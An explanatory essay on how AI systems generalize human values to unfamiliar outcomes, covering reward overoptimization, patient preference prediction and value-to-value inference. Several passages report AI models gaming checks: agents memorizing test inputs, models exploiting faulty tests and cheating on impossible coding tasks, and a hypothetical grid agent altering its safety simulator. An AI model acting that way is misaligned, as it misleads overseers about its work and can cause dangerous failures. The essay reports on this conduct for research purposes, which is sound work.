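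These gains show that a personal record can help a lot. (Three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops such simulations and a fourth owns shares in it, though they collected the data before the company existed.) But the interviews covered many of the same topics as the survey, such as family, work and politics. Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. Even so, the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions are stated in the interviews, and there is some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The Columbia twins, by contrast, had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality scales and reasoning tests.

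The model is also newer, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributes. The money games give a clue, because they used the same people, model and interviews. Participants decided, among other things, how much to share with a stranger and whether to trust one. The average error was 0.29 with the full personal data, 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.28 for a forecast that gave everyone the average choice. The personal record helped predict attitudes similar to ones the person had already described, but it didn't help predict these choices. The simulations were as hyper-rational in the games with the interviews as without them.

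In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report the highest correlation, 0.590, three times the Columbia figure and measured the same way. They used up to 766 answers from each of 500 people in a long-running German household survey to predict that person's answers to 183 other questions. More data helped most on questions where the person's answer was unusual, which is where an AI most needs help.

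However, they drew the 183 questions at random from the same survey, so for most of them the model could see the person's answers to closely related questions. Many concerned jobs, housing, income or migration, and only seven (3.8%) were about attitudes, values and personality. Guessing someone's income from their occupation and rent has little to do with predicting what they would think of something new. Kinzinger and Hartmann give a more favourable explanation, that the German survey contains more information about each individual than the American panel does, and both explanations could be true.

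Some of the disagreement comes from different ways of calculating a correlation. Zhang and Ma tested newer models on the American panel and used two methods. Most correlations across people on a single question were below 0.30, while correlations across questions for a single person were much higher. But a correlation across questions can be high even if the model has no information about Ben. Almost everyone agrees more strongly that they love their children than that they enjoy paying tax, and a model that reproduces this pattern will rank Ben's answers fairly well.

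### Patients who cannot speak

Hospitals already face a version of this problem. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married 26-year-old woman whose brain went without oxygen after her heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by a feeding tube. Like most people, she left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

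In many countries, relatives in this position should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. They know far more about the patient than any survey records, but they are not good at predicting the patient's choice. According to the studies that Earp and colleagues cite, relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. In those cases, the decision has to depend on the patient's own values. Relatives also find the responsibility very distressing.

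The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey a large number of people about what treatment they would want in various medical situations, and a program would look for links between their answers and their characteristics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, education, occupation and religion among the characteristics known to correlate with treatment preferences. For S, the program might find that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue. Earp and colleagues think such a program might well be more accurate than most relatives, though partly because relatives are not very accurate themselves.

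This predictor gives two women with the same age, religion and education the same prediction, even if one of them spent a year caring for a brother with a brain injury. Rid and Wendler also wanted the survey to record people's values and relevant experiences, which would help distinguish the two women. But each added item leaves fewer respondents who match the patient on every item. The program could do without full matches by adding up the items' separate effects, but the example of extra years with severe impairment suggests that in end-of-life decisions the effects often don't add up.

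Critics also objected on moral grounds that respecting patients means basing decisions on their own reasons, and that a prediction from other people's answers fails to do this even when it is correct. In 2024, Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalized version, a language model trained further on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records, past treatment decisions and answers to health questionnaires. It might predict that S, unlike most women of her age and background, would want the feeding to continue. The system is hypothetical, and Earp and colleagues say that much empirical work is needed to find out which kinds of data allow accurate predictions.

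A first test has since appeared in the journal *NEJM AI*. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that other researchers, including two critics of the idea, built a preliminary version using different machine-learning methods. Its mean accuracy was up to 70.6%, which its developers describe as on par with or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. This is a promising start, but about three predictions in ten were still wrong, and the decisions can be a matter of life and death.

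Earp and colleagues also cite a study, evidently the earlier version of Park's, in which a model with interview data reached "about 85%". That figure is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, and it concerns survey questions on familiar topics, so it is a poor guide to how well a model would predict S's wishes about tube feeding. The choice of data matters too. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and neither did adding more of them. The models were fairly old, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from whatever text a patient happens to leave behind.

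Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, describes a dilemma for the personalized predictor. If S once wrote what she thought about living in such a state, her family and doctors can read it themselves, with more context than a model would preserve. If she never did, the model has nothing of hers to use and can at best rely on correlations in the population.

The dilemma describes the two extremes well, but much of the evidence about a person lies between them. Park and colleagues mention a participant who was enrolled in school and never mentioned a supervisor at work. The model could infer that a full-time student probably has no job and therefore no supervisor. Similarly, S might have written nothing about feeding tubes but a great deal about what made her life worth living, and a reader who knows what a vegetative state is could draw conclusions from that. Marchegiani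 could correctly reply that the knowledge needed to draw those conclusions still comes from other people, but that knowledge is about vegetative states, and the evidence of what S cared about would still come from her.

Nobody can ask S, so it is hard to find out how often such predictions are right. Researchers instead describe hypothetical situations to people who can still answer, and compare their answers with the predictions. The 70.6% therefore measures agreement with what people say in advance, which can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict.

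## Why the problem grows with what an AI can bring about

De Font-Reaulx argues that the value generalization problem becomes more severe as an AI becomes more capable. There are three reasons to think so. First, a more capable AI can cause more outcomes, so it needs accurate values for more of them (the coverage effect). A program that predicts what one patient would think of tube feeding needs to be right only about that patient and that treatment, while an AI that ran a country's hospitals would need to be right about far more. Second, when the AI looks for the outcome with the highest V′, it tends to find one that V′ overrates (the selection effect). Third, its mistakes do more damage (the stakes effect).

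### Coverage

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an AI that can only choose the next song in a playlist. It doesn't need to know anything about scorpions or taxes, because it can't do anything about them. An AI with greater abilities than humans would need accurate values even for far-fetched catastrophes, where precedents are least helpful.

The number of outcomes can grow very quickly as an AI takes more steps. A program that picks one of ten songs needs ten ratings, but an agent that takes six steps, with ten options at each, can reach up to a million outcomes. People may care about many of these outcomes for the same reason, so the agent may have fewer than a million separate facts to learn.

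Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about people's values a safe goal has to contain. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. The outcomes fall at random into L groups, and only one group turns out to be within the AI's reach. The designers must fix the goal before they know which group it is, and the AI then brings about the reachable outcome that the goal ranks highest. The goal therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group, which gives

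information needed ≥ L × (information needed for one group)

If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designers want a safe result 90% of the time, each group requires about 8.5 bits. With a million groups, the goal needs at least 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte. That is small, but the numbers could be far larger for an agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

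The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, which rules out value generalization. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes form clusters and everything in a cluster has the same value. They expect the bound to stay high, because similar outcomes tend to be within reach in the same circumstances. But the second version leaves out any connection between clusters, such as the fear of death that connects people's attitudes to floods, fires and plagues. The result shows how hard it would be to specify values piece by piece, but not that an AI has to learn them that way.

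### Choosing the outcome with the highest rating

Companies often estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a company should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. A project can get the highest estimate because it is good or because someone overestimated it, and overestimation usually contributes.

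The effect is easiest to see when all the outcomes are equally good. Let the AI's rating errors be independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated outcome is then simply the one with the largest error:

| Number of outcomes | Expected error of the top-rated outcome |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

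Every choice is equally good here, so the only loss is a false expectation. When the true values differ, the error matters less to the choice. Smith and Winkler's correction to the paper (2007) gives figures for three options. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the highest estimate identifies the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected overestimate falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

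A wider search can give the person a better result even when the AI's errors are large. If true values vary as much as the errors do, the top-rated of ten outcomes has an expected true value of 1.1, and the top-rated of a million has an expected true value of 3.4, although the AI overestimates the second by more.

The danger comes when the errors are much larger for some outcomes than for others. Imagine that the best familiar outcome is worth 3 and the AI rates it correctly. The AI can also bring about some unfamiliar outcomes, all worth −10. Its ratings of these are right on average but have a standard deviation of 5. The chance that it rates at least one of them above 3, and so chooses a disaster, is about 5% with ten unfamiliar outcomes, 37% with 100, and 99% with 1,000.

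This example supports Armstrong's argument that an optimizing AI will favor the strange cases where people have defined its goal badly, because an outcome there can score high and still be bad. The AI doesn't have to look for such cases. Its ratings vary most where it knows least, so the highest ratings tend to be there. The strength of this effect depends on how many of these outcomes the AI can bring about and how inaccurate its ratings are.

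### Why things come apart at the extremes

The errors discussed so far have been random, but V′ can also be wrong because it tracks something correlated with what people value. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) starts by observing that grip strength and arm strength are closely related, yet the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arms.

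The strongest grip among 1,000 people is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between grip and arm strength is 0.9, that person's arm strength will be about 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.9 standard deviations above average, and about two people in 1,000 have stronger arms than that. Having the strongest grip takes general strength plus some advantage specific to hands, which doesn't make the arms stronger.

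Alexander applies this to happiness. Scandinavian countries rank first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries do when the questions are about positive emotions. Two people might learn the word "happy" from the same clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, and agree on nearly every case afterwards. They could still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier, because one gives more weight to how people rate their lives and the other to how they feel.

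Alexander thinks moral theories diverge in the same way, and much further. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But he suggests that taking utilitarianism to the extreme would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while taking a religious morality to the extreme would mean spending all our time singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. An AI that had observed only ordinary behaviour could learn any of these theories.

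Alexander doubts that his comparison with grip and arm strength works for moral theories, because the person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, while one theory's ideal world can be abominable according to another. A high correlation explains why the best outcome by one measure isn't quite the best by another, but not why it would be terrible. He suggests that moral theories are more like train lines that share a track through the middle of the San Francisco Bay Area and then run to opposite ends of the map.

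### A goal that leaves something out

One explanation is that the different things people care about compete for the same resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about a person who cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the features can't all increase without limit. The AI's goal includes only some of these features, and the AI keeps changing the world to maximize that goal.

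According to the theorem, the AI will eventually make the person worse off than any given level if two conditions hold. First, a big enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than that level. Second, a feature the designers left out must be able to fall low enough. The result doesn't depend on which features they leave out or how the AI searches.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers leave it out of the goal, along with diversity. A simpler version has only engagement, x, and well-being, y, with x + y = 4 because users have limited time. The users' loss is 2⁻ˣ + 2⁻ʸ, so each further unit of either feature helps less than the last. The numbers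 are invented, and 0 is a point on the scale, not a complete absence.

| Engagement (the AI's goal) | Well-being (omitted) | Users' loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 8 | −4 | 16 |
| 12 | −8 | 256 |

At first, the AI helps, because users were getting too little engagement. After the second row, every gain in engagement does more harm than good, but the AI's goal does not include the harm. If well-being could not fall below 0, the loss would never exceed 1.06, which is why the theorem needs the second condition.

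A V′ learned from past cases can easily omit features in this way, since it gives no weight to a feature that none of those cases had. But the theorem applies only to features that the goal ignores completely. Suppose the recommender counts well-being but gives it a hundredth of the proper weight. It then minimizes 2⁻ˣ + 0.01 × 2⁻ʸ, and stops when engagement is about 5.3 and well-being about −1.3. The users' loss is about 2.5, which is five times the lowest possible loss but not unlimited. In a case like this, knowing that something matters at all helps more than knowing exactly how much it matters.

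Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the AI can safely pursue an incomplete goal if it leaves the omitted features unchanged. It would need to know what those features are or change almost nothing, and they expect this to remain difficult. People can also benefit if they revise the goal often enough, provided the AI doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than they can react.

### Accurate on the data, wrong after optimization

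Developers usually check a learned goal by comparing its predictions with human judgements that were not used in training. This can miss a mistake that determines what the AI does. A V′ that is right about 99,999 outcomes in 100,000 and overrates the other one by 100 points has an average error of 0.001, and a test on 1,000 random outcomes has a 99% chance of missing the mistake. But if the overrated outcome has the highest rating, an AI that can cause any of the outcomes will choose that one every time.

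The standard way of training chatbots has the same weakness. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides the reward into a part that reflects what people find acceptable and a spurious part. The spurious part can come to dominate as optimization gets more aggressive. In one of the paper's examples, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward had looked predictive beforehand.

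In practice too, a reward model that performs better before optimization doesn't guarantee a better result afterwards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before giving a score consistently did better on held-back judgements than models that give a score straight away. Their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers trained a chatbot against them.

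Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the result depends on both data and optimization. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its choices between pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues had found in a similar experiment in 2023 that the true reward first rises with optimization and then falls. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

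√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimization has moved the chatbot from its original behaviour. Once K exceeds log M, the data can't support further gains. More data raises this ceiling very slowly. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter.

The theory treats the answers' values as independent, so a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it. The reward models in the experiments could generalize between answers, but the formula still explained at least 97% of the variation. Apparently, the models didn't learn enough about new answers to avoid the slow growth. The judge was another AI, whose preferences may be simpler or stranger than a person's, so the exact rate may not apply to human values.

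### Stronger models and larger tasks

Programming provides a rough test of what happens as models get stronger. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data-reading program to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one might join them, group the results and filter the groups. The visible tests correspond to S, and the hidden ones check behaviour outside it.

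Every agent got nearly perfect scores on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, which narrowed the gap between the two scores but never closed it. The gap grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

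Zhao and colleagues call this a measure of reward hacking, or scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. Some agents clearly did this, including one whose 2,900-line "compiler" had memorized the test inputs. But an agent that makes honest mistakes also produces a gap, so part of the stronger models' advantage may just be better programming. The effect of size fits the coverage argument, since the number of possible feature interactions grows much faster than the number of tests, but length explains only about a fifth of the variation.

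Studies of deliberate cheating give mixed results on whether stronger models cheat more. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found in *ImpossibleBench* that more capable models generally exploited faulty tests more often, but that newer Claude models did so less than an older one. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 tasks and found that recent Claude models no longer showed the reward hacking users had reported in early ones. More of the models still tended to cheat on harder tasks. Greater ability makes cheating possible, but training evidently has a strong effect on whether a model cheats.

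### The cost of a mistake

If a program that recommends music overrates a song, the listener loses three minutes. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its goal is based on the number of outages and whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, and it changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The agent's mistake about what people want may be no bigger than the music program's, but it could lead to a catastrophic blackout.

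In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that errors in learned goals have done little harm because AIs could not do much and were not very good at pursuing goals in new situations. Both limits are weakening. In SpecBench, for example, agents build whole systems.

High stakes also make the errors harder to find. When a listener skips a song, the program learns from the skip and S grows. *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a "distributional leap" from situations where an AI can't do catastrophic harm to ones where it can. Developers can't test its values in the dangerous situations, because a failed test would be a catastrophe, so they have to predict how it will behave there from safer situations.

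### Could better predictions keep up?

A more capable AI may also be better at predicting what people value. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to tidy a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards because it lacked common sense. Google's Gemini model can now predict that the owner probably cares about the house of cards. Better predictions reduce the coverage and selection effects, but they don't make the remaining mistakes less harmful.

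The AI may not need to improve much. Going from ten equally good outcomes to a million makes the expected error of the top choice about three times as large, so making the AI's rating errors a third as large would offset the increase. In the example with disasters worth −10, halving the standard deviation of the errors from 5 to 2.5 cuts the chance of choosing one of 1,000 disasters from 99% to about 0.01%. With a million disasters, the chance rises to nearly 10%. But greater accuracy helps only if it extends to unfamiliar outcomes, not just the ones the AI already knows well.

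Smith and Winkler's remedy for the selection effect is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and to move unreliable estimates further. If unfamiliar outcomes of some kind are usually worth about −10, with a standard deviation of 1, and the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 5, only 1/(1 + 25), or about 4%, of any difference from −10 should count. A rating of 6 then becomes −10 + 0.04 × 16, or about −9.4, and the AI does not pursue the outcome. To make this adjustment, the AI has to know how good such outcomes usually are and how reliable its own ratings are, which is hard when the outcomes have no precedent.

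An AI also has to use its knowledge of what people want. Dragan now worries less about models lacking this knowledge than about developers training them towards a separately learned reward instead of using it. Asking the model isn't yet a reliable alternative, since Dragan found that one model gave opposite answers to a moral question depending on whether the prompt asked it to explain itself. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that a model's actions can also differ from its answers. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of its attempts at impossible coding tasks. Such a model may still have a good idea of what the user would think of cheating.

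### Obvious disasters and modest goals

Many extreme outcomes are easy to recognize as bad because they would destroy other things that people are known to value. Most people would quickly reject Alexander's universe of drugged rats, for example. This greatly reduces the coverage problem, since one judgement can settle many outcomes. It also helps with the stakes, because many of the worst outcomes are among those that are easy to recognize.

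It helps less with selection, because an AI that recognizes 99.9% of a million possible disasters still misses 1,000, and it may rate those highly enough to choose them. Marklund and colleagues make the related point that designers can rule out any particular failure once they have noticed it but can't list them all in advance. A general understanding of why disasters are bad would work better than a list, as long as it also lets the AI recognize the disasters that look attractive.

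An AI also doesn't have to choose the outcome it rates highest. If it picked at random from the top tenth of a large set of equally good outcomes, its expected error would be about 1.75 standard deviations whether there were a thousand outcomes or a million. Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimization can beat doing nothing useful, even when the goal contains very little information about people's values. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Their proof shows that a suitable goal and amount of optimization exist, provided some of the AI's default ways of acting are better than others, but not how to find them.

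Existing models may not fully maximize anyway. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and separated consistent errors from ones that varied between attempts. The share of errors that varied grew as models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but, in several settings, less consistent on hard ones. The study's frontier models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

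An inconsistent AI is less likely to keep steering towards the same overrated outcome, which weakens the selection effect. But it still needs accurate values for every outcome it might cause, and its mistakes are just as harmful. Hägele and colleagues compare failures caused by inconsistency to industrial accidents. For example, an AI that runs an electricity grid erratically can black out a city without pursuing any goal.

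## Inferring unknown values from known ones

De Font-Reaulx does not know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. De Font-Reaulx infers this from the cousin's almost certain desire to stay healthy and unhurt, which a scorpion threatens, and not from anything the cousin has done about scorpions. People can use the same reasoning to predict how others would feel about a catastrophe that has never happened.

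De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI should solve the value generalization problem by value-to-value inference, which means working out a person's unknown values from known ones. Philosophers call a value intrinsic if a person holds it for its own sake, and instrumental if the person holds it because of what the outcome leads to. The paper quotes David Hume on a man who exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain. If most values belong to chains like this one, an AI that knows the intrinsic values at the ends of these chains, and what the person believes about causes, can work out the instrumental values.

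The scorpion example is not the best evidence for the idea, because many people have reacted to scorpions and an AI could predict the cousin's reaction from theirs. But precedents don't easily explain how fast the prediction changes when the reasons change. If people learned that the cousin breeds a harmless species and keeps the tank beside the bed, most would reverse their prediction at once, even if they had never heard of such a person.

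### From actions to goals

The proposal extends the Bayesian theory of mind, which can help an AI judge whether Ben wanted the anchovies he picked up. The version that de Font-Reaulx builds on comes from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They assume that people choose actions that serve their goals fairly efficiently, and then run this assumption in reverse:

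P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

This is the same calculation as for Ben's anchovies. The ∝ sign means the model still has to scale the results to add up to 1.

Baker and colleagues tested the model by showing 16 people animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that gave a short route to goal B. When the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the alien's latest steps fitted both equally well. The participants evidently reasoned that an alien heading for B would have used the gap.

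Across 99 animations, the best version of the model, which allowed the alien's goal to change, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average judgements. A crude rule based only on the alien's last step had a correlation of 0.96, so the two were too similar to distinguish on most of the animations. The model did better in cases like the gap, where the earlier path mattered. The aliens also had only three visible goals and full knowledge of the maze. Baker and colleagues left the harder task of inferring unknown beliefs for later work.

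De Font-Reaulx extends the model from actions to values. Just as a wish to reach goal B explains why someone takes the short route to it, a wish to avoid flu explains why someone wants a vaccination.

### The value of a vaccination

An appendix to de Font-Reaulx's paper gives a formula for the value of an outcome o that may affect other outcomes x₁ to xₙ:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

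Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o. Its impact on another outcome x is the expected value if o happens minus the expected value if it doesn't:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

The probabilities come from the person's own world model, which is their picture of what causes what.

The paper's example is a woman called Miriam who is considering a flu vaccination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She believes that her risk of flu this winter is 4% with the vaccine and 10% without it. The impact of the vaccine is

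(−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = −4 + 10 = +6

If the injection also gives her a sore arm, which she rates at −1, the vaccination is worth +5. For someone who knows they are immune to flu, the vaccine doesn't change the risk, so its impact is 0 and the vaccination's total value is just the value of the sore arm.

The probabilities have to describe what the vaccine causes, not just what tends to accompany it. Suppose doctors mainly vaccinate frail people, so that 12% of vaccinated people catch flu but only 10% of the others do. With these figures, the formula would give the vaccine an impact of −2. De Font-Reaulx therefore recommends the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do-operator", P(x | do(o)), which describes what would happen if something brought about o without changing anything that normally causes o. Miriam would be no frailer than before, so the vaccine's calculated impact would reflect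 the protection it gives her.

The formula also differs from the usual calculation in reinforcement learning, which gives the total expected value of a situation. That calculation gives Miriam's situation after the injection a score of −4 for the risk of flu. It gives the same score to a neighbour whose natural resistance keeps the risk at 4% with or without the vaccine. The formula gives the injection an impact of 6 for Miriam and 0 for the neighbour, which is a better guide to how much each wants it.

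### Reasoning backwards

An AI can also start from what Miriam does. Suppose it doesn't know how much she minds flu, and considers −100 and −10 equally likely. Counting the sore arm, the vaccination is worth +5 to her in the first case and 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 in the second. To use Bayes' rule, the AI needs an assumption about how values lead to choices. Baker and colleagues assume that better options are more likely but not certain. For a choice between doing something and not doing it, a simple version of their rule is

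P(Miriam has the vaccine) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ⱽ)

where V is the value of the vaccination. This gives 99% if she rates flu at −100 and 40% if she rates it at −10. After seeing her get vaccinated, the AI should put the chance that she rates flu at −100 at 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.40), or about 71%.

The AI can now predict how much Miriam would value something new, such as a nasal spray with no side effects that would cut her risk of flu next winter from 10% to 5%. The spray would be worth 5 to her if she rates flu at −100, and 0.5 if she rates it at −10. Seeing her get vaccinated raised the value the AI expects from 2.75 to 3.7. The AI has no reactions to copy, because neither Miriam nor anyone else has heard of the spray.

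### An outcome with no precedent

The same arithmetic works for a catastrophe. Suppose a microbe that digests plastic escapes from a laboratory and spreads around the world, eating the insulation off cables and the tubing in hospitals. The AI has never seen anyone react to such an event, but it knows how Ben feels about some of the consequences:

| Consequence | Ben's value | Chance without the microbe | Chance with it | Impact |
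|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months without electricity | −400 | 1% | 41% | −160 |
| His father dies for lack of treatment | −900 | 5% | 15% | −90 |
| Beaches free of plastic | 10 | 0% | 80% | +8 |

If Ben has no feelings about the microbe itself, the total is −242. A recommender would give the microbe the same default forecast as any other unrated item. A system that relied on descriptions might do worse by predicting that Ben would be pleased, because he has welcomed earlier news about removing plastic from the sea.

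The figure is only as accurate as the chances in the table, and Ben may have no idea what a microbe like this would do. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Even if the microbe had only a tenth of the predicted effect on electricity and on his father's survival, the total would still be −17. This is why de Font-Reaulx thinks people's attitudes to large catastrophes should be easy to infer.

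### Why a list of ratings is not enough

De Font-Reaulx points out that a utility function can't represent one value as the reason for another. Unlike Miriam, Rosa doesn't mind flu, but she gets a day off work for being vaccinated, which she rates at 6. Miriam gets the day off too, but doesn't care about it.

| Outcome | Miriam | Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination this winter | 5 | 5 |
| Vaccination after learning that she is immune | −1 | 5 |
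| Vaccination without the day off | 5 | −1 |
| A painless spray that works as well, with no day off | 6 | 0 |

A utility function can contain all of these numbers, but someone who sees only the first row can't calculate the rest. Knowing the reasons behind the numbers as well would let them work out the other rows.

De Font-Reaulx also criticizes inverse reinforcement learning for confusing reward with value. A reward function is supposed to represent how good or bad an experience is in itself, like r(o) in the formula, while V also includes the value of everything the outcome leads to. If an algorithm observes Miriam getting vaccinated and infers that vaccination is rewarding, it has mistaken V for r. It has no basis for inferring that she dislikes flu, and it might arrange for her to have an injection every week.

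This is somewhat unfair, since an algorithm of this kind can include a world model and assign the reward to being free of flu. De Font-Reaulx agrees that reinforcement learning has the basic tools. But as long as the vaccine always works, a reward for being vaccinated explains her behaviour equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, the AI would have to see what she does in a year when the vaccine doesn't match the virus, or ask her why she got vaccinated.

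*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often, but if she prefers ice cream and chose vegetables for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. The paper argues that the usual methods of learning rewards fail to distinguish these cases. It also shows that in some environments an AI that treats a means as an end causes very bad outcomes.

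### Things people value for their own sake

The formula calculates the impacts of an outcome, but has to be given the outcome's intrinsic value. If the tiger became extinct, this would have almost no effect on Ben's health, income or family, so the impacts would add up to roughly nothing. If he would still be deeply upset, it is because he values the tiger's survival for its own sake, and the AI can't infer that from his other values. The formula also can't predict whether Nora, the vegetarian, would find cultivated meat disgusting. It would be even harder to predict how someone would value an entirely new kind of experience, such as a sense that no human has ever had.

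An AI could combine the two approaches by learning intrinsic values from precedent and using the formula for everything that affects those values. Precedent is available because there is a long record of people's reactions to pain, hunger and loneliness. For the worst catastrophes, an error in r(o) might hardly matter, because the impacts are so large. The fewer intrinsic values people have, the fewer observations the AI would need. It would need only a few if Hume's chains all ended in pain and pleasure, but de Font-Reaulx says that this has turned out to be empirically implausible. Yudkowsky's example of a mother's love for her daughter suggests that there are many more intrinsic values.

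De Font-Reaulx also cites a large body of neuroscience suggesting that the brain calculates expected values in a common currency. This supports the idea that people derive many of their values from other values they hold. It doesn't show how many basic values the calculation uses, or that people would judge a very strange outcome by the same process.

### What the person believes

Two people can have the same intrinsic values and want opposite things. A man might rate flu at −100, as Miriam does, but think the vaccine is useless. The vaccine is then worth −1 to him, because of the sore arm. If the AI assumes that he shares Miriam's beliefs and sees him refuse the vaccine, the earlier calculation gives only a 1% chance that he minds flu as much as she does. If the AI instead allows for a 20% chance that he considers the vaccine useless, the chance that he minds flu as much as Miriam does rises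 to about 20%.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) uses simulated mazes in which a person can reach some goals only through notches in the obstacles. Someone who doesn't consider the notches will head for another goal, and an algorithm that ignores this may conclude that the person prefers that goal. To avoid this mistake, the paper proposes inferring the person's rewards and their picture of the maze together.

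Newer systems can infer beliefs without examples labelled with the right answer. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that treats a person's beliefs as hidden variables and learns them from behaviour. When the researchers altered the inferred beliefs, the predicted actions changed systematically, so the model was using those beliefs to make its predictions. It often matched or beat rival methods at predicting actions, though the standard tests involve a single step and only a few possible beliefs.

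The best reply to the objection is that beliefs are often easier to find out than values. Nearly everyone believes that scorpions sting and that hospitals need electricity, and an AI can ask about the beliefs that vary. But a value that an AI infers correctly may still rest on a mistake. De Font-Reaulx mentions a smoker who wouldn't smoke if they knew what it did to their health, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke.

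### Counting the same harm twice

The formula can count the same harm twice. Suppose Miriam minds flu only because it always gives her a week of fever, which she never gets from anything else, so she rates both at −100. The vaccine lowers the chance of each by six percentage points. If the AI lists both outcomes, it adds 6 for flu and 6 for fever and gets 12, although the vaccine has prevented only one kind of suffering. The estimate for the microbe may have the same flaw. If Ben rates months without electricity at −400 partly because he fears for his father, the table counts some of that fear twice.

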